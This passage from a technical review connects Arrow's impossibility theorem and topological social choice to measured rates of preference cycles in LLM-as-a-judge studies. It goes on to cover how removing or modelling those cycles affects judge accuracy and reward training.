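Removing two neighbouring rankings cuts the band and leaves a contractible strip. If the two removed are ACB and CAB, which both put B last, the four remaining rankings are single-peaked. This means that the items can be placed on a line, here in the order A, B, C, so that each voter prefers items closer to their favourite over more distant ones on the same side. Non-dictatorial rules exist for such rankings. Baryshnikov and others therefore conjectured that Arrow's conditions can be satisfied exactly when the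 shape of the permitted profiles is contractible.

*A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol, 2022) shows by a simple example that a rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator even when the permitted profiles form a shape with holes. In the example, A and B are right-wing parties and C is left-wing, so no voter ranks C between A and B. The first of two voters decides the order of A and B, and the second decides whether C goes above or below both, so the result is always a ranking. This doesn't contradict the Chichilnisky–Heal theorem, because the rule isn't anonymous.

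The same paper proves Arrow's theorem for two voters and three items by counting how often a closed path winds around a point. It also identifies exactly which restrictions on the two voters' profiles allow a non-dictatorial rule. Lara, Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol say in *A Generalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Through Combinatorial Topology* that no complete description of such restrictions seems to exist for the general case.

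Contractibility remains a useful condition for other kinds of rule. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) allows ties and replaces continuity with a condition for finite sets. Under this condition, if voters turn some strict preferences into ties, the result may do the same but can't gain or reverse a strict preference. If an anonymous and unanimous rule meets this condition, every connected piece of the set of permitted preferences is contractible. It is unknown whether the converse holds. Fang excludes the preference that ties every item, which matters because including it makes the full set contractible. A rule can then keep only the strict preferences that survive in a common coarser ranking, and tie everything if there are none.

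### One dataset or every possible dataset

These theorems can't diagnose a conflict in a particular dataset because they are about rules that must handle many possible profiles. Three voters who all rank A over B over C have no conflict, while Condorcet's voters have a cycle. Both profiles belong to the same set of possible profiles, and the shape of that set doesn't depend on which one the analyst collected. The dimension of H¹ has a similar limitation because it depends on the graph and the maps but not on the judgments.

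Conditions on aggregation rules usually can't be tested on one profile. Lauwers calls independence and continuity inter-profile conditions because each compares a rule's results for different profiles. Jiang and colleagues cite the impossibility theorems as showing that inconsistency is inevitable in any sufficiently sophisticated way of combining preferences. That is true of a rule's behaviour across all profiles, but it doesn't mean that a given dataset contains a cycle. Sargsyan similarly distinguishes topological social choice from a method for finding which sources conflict.

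An analyst can find out whether the majority preferences in a dataset contain a cycle by computing the strongly connected components of the majority graph. Checking whether the rankings are single-peaked is less direct. If they are, and the number of voters is odd, there is no cycle, but if they aren't, the analyst still needs to compute the components.

Arrow's theorem matters when the analyst has found a cycle and must still choose a rule for producing a ranking. HodgeRank and the Kemeny ranking violate independence, so adding or removing a third response can change the order of two others. A rule that always follows one trusted source violates non-dictatorship. Sargsyan's merged stalk satisfies both conditions by sometimes returning no ranking.

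## What cycles have been found in judgments by people and language models?

Language models that act as judges produce cycles, but not often. When a judge picks a winner for nearly every pair, recent studies imply that between 0.25% and about 5% of triples form a cycle, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided the winners. Published rates of inconsistency go as high as 83%, mostly because researchers count different things. There is less evidence about people, because the preference data that developers use to train models rarely include the comparisons that could form a cycle.

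### Close competitors produce more cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers, two at a time. It compared each pair four times, twice in each order, and each time gave a probability that a particular answer was better. The researchers averaged the four probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

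If each of three pairs can end in a win, loss or tie, there are 27 possible combinations, and 14 of them break transitivity. Only two of those 14 are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. When the tie band is removed, only cycles can break transitivity, and the rate of violations falls sharply.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties allowed | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties allowed | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
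|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo, the number of cycles rose from two when the models were far apart to 23 when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Its verdicts mostly followed the position of the answers, so averaging over both orders put many pairs near 0.5, which produced many ties but few cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the remaining pairs. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate is not evidence of good judgment.

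The second measure, which is more sensitive, compares the observed probability for each pair with the one the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two pairs. The two probabilities are equal if and only if the log-odds have no curl. The average discrepancy for GPT-4-Turbo was between 0.11 and 0.14, and was highest when the models being compared were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it was about 0.26 in every row of the table.

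When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models with one another, averaging over instructions removed the cycles, so the models' overall win rates contained none. But a cycle appeared when the researchers used one randomly chosen verdict per comparison instead of four: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. When the researchers ranked the models by win rate against one fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank for every choice of opponent. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%, but took many more comparisons.

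Newer judges still produce cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models judge sets of four responses and found a cycle in 5.0% of sets with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Four responses contain four triples, at most two of which can be circular, so these rates correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triples. A different prompt cut Qwen3-32B's rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, largely by producing more ties, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%.

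### Consistency within a run and between runs

*Can LLMs Rank?* asked three small models to decide who should get scarce help first, using records of 1,584 households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and 500 emergency department visits. Each model compared a random 40% of the pairs, then did so again with a fresh random sample. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, measures how free each run was of circular triads. Kendall's τ measures how similar the two resulting rankings were, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

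| Data | Llama-3-8B: ζ, τ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: ζ, τ | Qwen2.5-7B: ζ, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ in all three, and also for single adults, the remaining group of households. Circular triads made up between 1.8% and 5.2% of triples across the four datasets. Some differences in τ are tiny, however. The three models are within 0.003 of each other on emergency patients, which is too close to rank them with only two runs each. Qwen's lead for families is more convincing.

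ζ and τ can favor different models because ζ falls with every cycle, including one that the judge would repeat every time, whereas τ falls only if the final ranking changes. A judge with stable cycles can therefore have a low ζ and a high τ, and Qwen may be such a judge. τ also depends on the amount of data. In a simulation with 30 items, τ was about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs and rose as the share increased, while the estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86. *Can LLMs Rank?* therefore recommends first comparing every pair among about 30 items, which takes 435 judgments. More comparisons won't fix a low ζ, but they may help if only τ is low.

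The paper also reports that the share of circular triads stays about the same as the number of people grows. It concludes that the models' errors, unlike those in the Bradley–Terry model, do not depend on how far apart two people are in the ranking. The result doesn't support this conclusion. The researchers varied the number of people by taking random subsets of one dataset. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the whole dataset, so the expected share would have stayed the same whatever caused the errors.

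### Cycles in the effect of presentation order

Some judges read a whole list of responses at once, and the order of the list affects their verdict. This effect can have a curl. For example, A may gain from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. This cycle in the order effect can exist even if the judge's underlying preferences are transitive.

A common remedy is to average over rotations of the list: ABC, BCA and CAB. Every response then appears once in every position, which cancels a general bias towards, say, the first position. But all three rotations have the same cyclic order, and Yuan and Yuan (2026) prove in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that averaging over them leaves the cyclic effect, or curl, unchanged. Reversing the list to CBA reverses the effect. They recommend Williams designs, which for an even number of responses use no more orders than rotation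 does but include the reverse of each one.

They tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions and used five of them to judge sets of four responses. The judges saw all 24 orders of each of 500 sets. Averaging verdicts over rotations left 6.0% to 10.8% of the order effect, and averaging over a Williams design left 3.3% to 7.7%. Rotation keeps all of the curl and some other effects, so the 6.0% to 10.8% is an upper limit on the curl's share. The corresponding limits for six-option questions were 4.5% to 13.5%, so most of the order effect is not cyclic in either case.

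Switching from rotation to a Williams design raised the judges' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Yuan and Yuan describe the role of curl as unconfirmed. They had registered a test of whether curl explains why rotation can do worse than random pairs of opposite orders, and the result was not significant (p = 0.146).

The problem doesn't arise when a judge sees only two responses at a time, because showing both orders covers every possible order.

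### Why human preference data rarely show cycles

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human labels in AlpacaEval cover about 650 questions, with four people judging the same two responses to each. A cycle needs at least three responses, so these labels can show disagreement but not a cycle.

Datasets with more responses per question have the same problem if they cover few of the pairs. If each pair independently has a 10% chance of being in the dataset, the chance that all three pairs of a given triple are there is only 0.1%. With a 40% chance for each pair, it is 6.4%.

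Showing that one person is inconsistent is harder still, because the same person must judge all three pairs. If ten annotators divide up a complete set of pairs at random, the same annotator judges all three pairs of a given triple only 1% of the time. In the other 99%, any cycle mixes judgments from different people. Asking each annotator to rank a whole list would give complete data, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so this would hide any cycles that pairwise questions might reveal.

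Pooled votes can at least show whether there are cycles among models, rather than among individual responses. In Luo and Liu's Chatbot Arena analysis, item scores left 20% of the flow unexplained, but this is not a rate of cycles because noise and uneven margins also contribute to it. There appears to be no comparable rate for the individual responses in a human dataset used to train models.

### Does removing cycles help?

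Yu and colleagues filtered cycles out of the verdicts they used to train a judge model. The verdicts came from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, which compared answers from 14 models. If a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, they treated it as a tie, with arrows in both directions. Within each strongly connected component, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which removed about 20% of the data.

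They then used seven other models to measure the share of answers that belonged to a non-transitive component, which was 64.3% for judges trained on all the data and 50.5% for judges trained on the filtered data. Removing a random 20% of the data made almost no difference. Filtering made the judges more consistent but only slightly more accurate, as their average agreement with human labels rose from 66.5% to 67.1%.

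Qwen2.5-Max averaged 68%, and the small judge reached 83% on one set of questions before this training. These percentages are high because one tie can put many answers into a component. If a judge ranks the answers perfectly except that its verdict on the best and worst depends on which comes first, all the answers count as non-transitive, as in the earlier ten-item example. When the filter can rank a tied pair, it also discards one of the two contradictory verdicts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less position bias, and so fewer ties, rather than from fewer cycles.

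Liu and colleagues removed cycles while training a chatbot. For each prompt, a judge compared several of the chatbot's responses. They used a fast approximate method to put the responses in order, then deleted the verdicts that contradicted that order. Each response's reward was its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with standard deviations over five training runs.

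| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rates, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Verdicts deleted at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Contradictory verdicts deleted | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The gain is 1.3 points over win rates, or about two standard errors, but only 0.4 points over HodgeRank. The 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and win rates is a reason for more caution, because the two rewards should have been nearly identical. When every pair has a winner, HodgeRank's scores, like Borda counts, are the win rates on a different scale, and the training method rescales the rewards within each set. Ties may explain part of the gap, but variation between training runs probably explains much of it.

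In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used cycles to decide which questions to trust. They took 80 questions in eight categories and wrote four paraphrases of each. A judge compared 20 models' answers to every version, which gave 50 comparison graphs per category. The researchers kept the 25 with the fewest short cycles, ranked the models using samples of 20 of these, and measured the distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite.

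| Graphs used | GPT-5 as judge | Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All versions, no filtering | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.070 | 0.087 |
| Fewest cycles overall | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| At most two versions of each question, fewest cycles | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Filtering gave the best average for both judges, although at least one other method did better in five of the eight categories with GPT-5 and four with Prometheus. In the last row, choosing the least cyclic versions of every question did no better than random choice with GPT-5 and gave only part of the gain with Prometheus. Much of the benefit therefore comes from dropping whole questions, probably those on which the models' answers were too similar to rank. This helps in building a leaderboard but doesn't fix the judgments on the remaining questions.

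### Modelling cycles instead of removing them

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* keeps the cycles and gives them their own term in the reward model. The log-odds that response i beats response j are

```
r_i − r_j  +  v_iᵀ W v_j        with Wᵀ = −W
```

The first part is the usual difference in scores. The second part uses a vector v for each response, and the condition on W makes this part change sign when i and j are swapped, so it can represent a cycle.

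An earlier model used only the second term, which makes it hard to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two-dimensional vectors, a response beats those whose vectors lie within 180 degrees of its own in one direction. Three responses can form a cycle only if their vectors surround the origin, and then no fourth response can beat all three. Using more dimensions helps, but the paper proves that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is still a cycle for which no response can beat every member. Adding the scores r removes the problem.

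The combined model outperformed both the Bradley–Terry model and the earlier one on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model recognises the better response. In the example the paper highlights, which uses Gemma-2B-it as the base model, the improvement was 1.23%. The gain was especially clear on questions with several equally good answers. The extra term is therefore useful, but the gain isn't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, since a more flexible model can also predict transitive preferences better.

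The size of the second term doesn't measure cycles either. The two parts separate fully only if the vectors average to zero, which the paper assumes. If they average to a nonzero m, the second term contains v_iᵀWm, which acts as an extra score for response i.

### What causes the cycles?

GPT-4-Turbo may have produced more cycles when the models were close because its judgments of nearly equal responses were noisy, or because it weighed several criteria. Cycles of the second kind also need close competitors, since no weighting can reverse the verdict when one response is better on every criterion. Closeness alone therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

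Xu and colleagues tried to isolate position bias by looking at instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. With the three close models, only one of these 217 instructions was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. They take the remaining non-transitive cases as evidence that the judge's criteria also cause cycles, but with these models there is only one such case. The difference doesn't prove that position bias causes the other cycles, because swapping the order reverses a verdict most easily when the responses are nearly equal.

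Their experiments with prompts also suggest that position bias is only part of the explanation. Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of non-transitive ones from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria only reduced the 68 to 64. The judge still has to weigh the criteria on a checklist against each other, so this doesn't rule out multiple criteria as a cause of cycles.

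Liu and colleagues assume in their model that cycles are random errors. They report that reversing suspect verdicts gave a score of 51.0, while deleting them gave 52.9. That comparison doesn't show whether the judge would give the same verdicts again.

Pooling different people's judgments could easily explain a cycle in a human dataset, as Condorcet's voters show, but an analyst can check this only if the dataset records who made each judgment. Pooling different people can't explain a cycle in one model's verdicts.

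An experiment could distinguish between the four explanations by having the same sources judge all three pairs in each triple, repeatedly and in both orders. The sources would then judge the pairs again, using one criterion at a time.

| Cause of the cycle | Repeat the question | Swap the responses | Ask about one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | answers vary | no systematic change | answers still vary |
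| Position bias | same answers | answers follow the position | answers still follow the position |
| Several criteria | same answers | same answers | each criterion gives a ranking |
| Pooling | each person's own answers form a ranking | same for each person | same for each person |

Majority votes over the repeats can still form cycles by chance. If three responses are exactly equal, this happens a quarter of the time, however many times the judge answers. The earlier test for transitive populations is better suited. If the source only switches between rankings, the shares of answers for A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 2. With 20 independent answers per pair, a total above about 2.3, or an average of 77%, would be good evidence of a real cycle. The analyst should collect these answers after choosing which triples to study, since triples chosen because they formed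 a cycle will include many that did so by chance. A model at temperature 0 may repeat itself, so rewording the question gives more informative repeats.

None of these studies used the full design. Xu and colleagues came closest, but they asked only twice in each order and never about one criterion at a time.

### Have sheaf methods been used on real annotations?

No published study appears to have used sheaf methods other than Hodge decomposition to find inconsistency in real annotation data. Sargsyan used only simulated rankings, and Liu's sheaf networks classified real crowd workers in a graph but did not compare their judgments.

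The datasets in the studies of model judges wouldn't test these methods well. They mostly have one judge comparing every pair, so there is no source graph to examine. If several judges compared every pair, the obstruction locus would only show which judges disagreed. A useful test would need annotators who each saw different but overlapping sets of items, a record of who made each judgment, and some errors in known locations, so that researchers could check whether the method found them.
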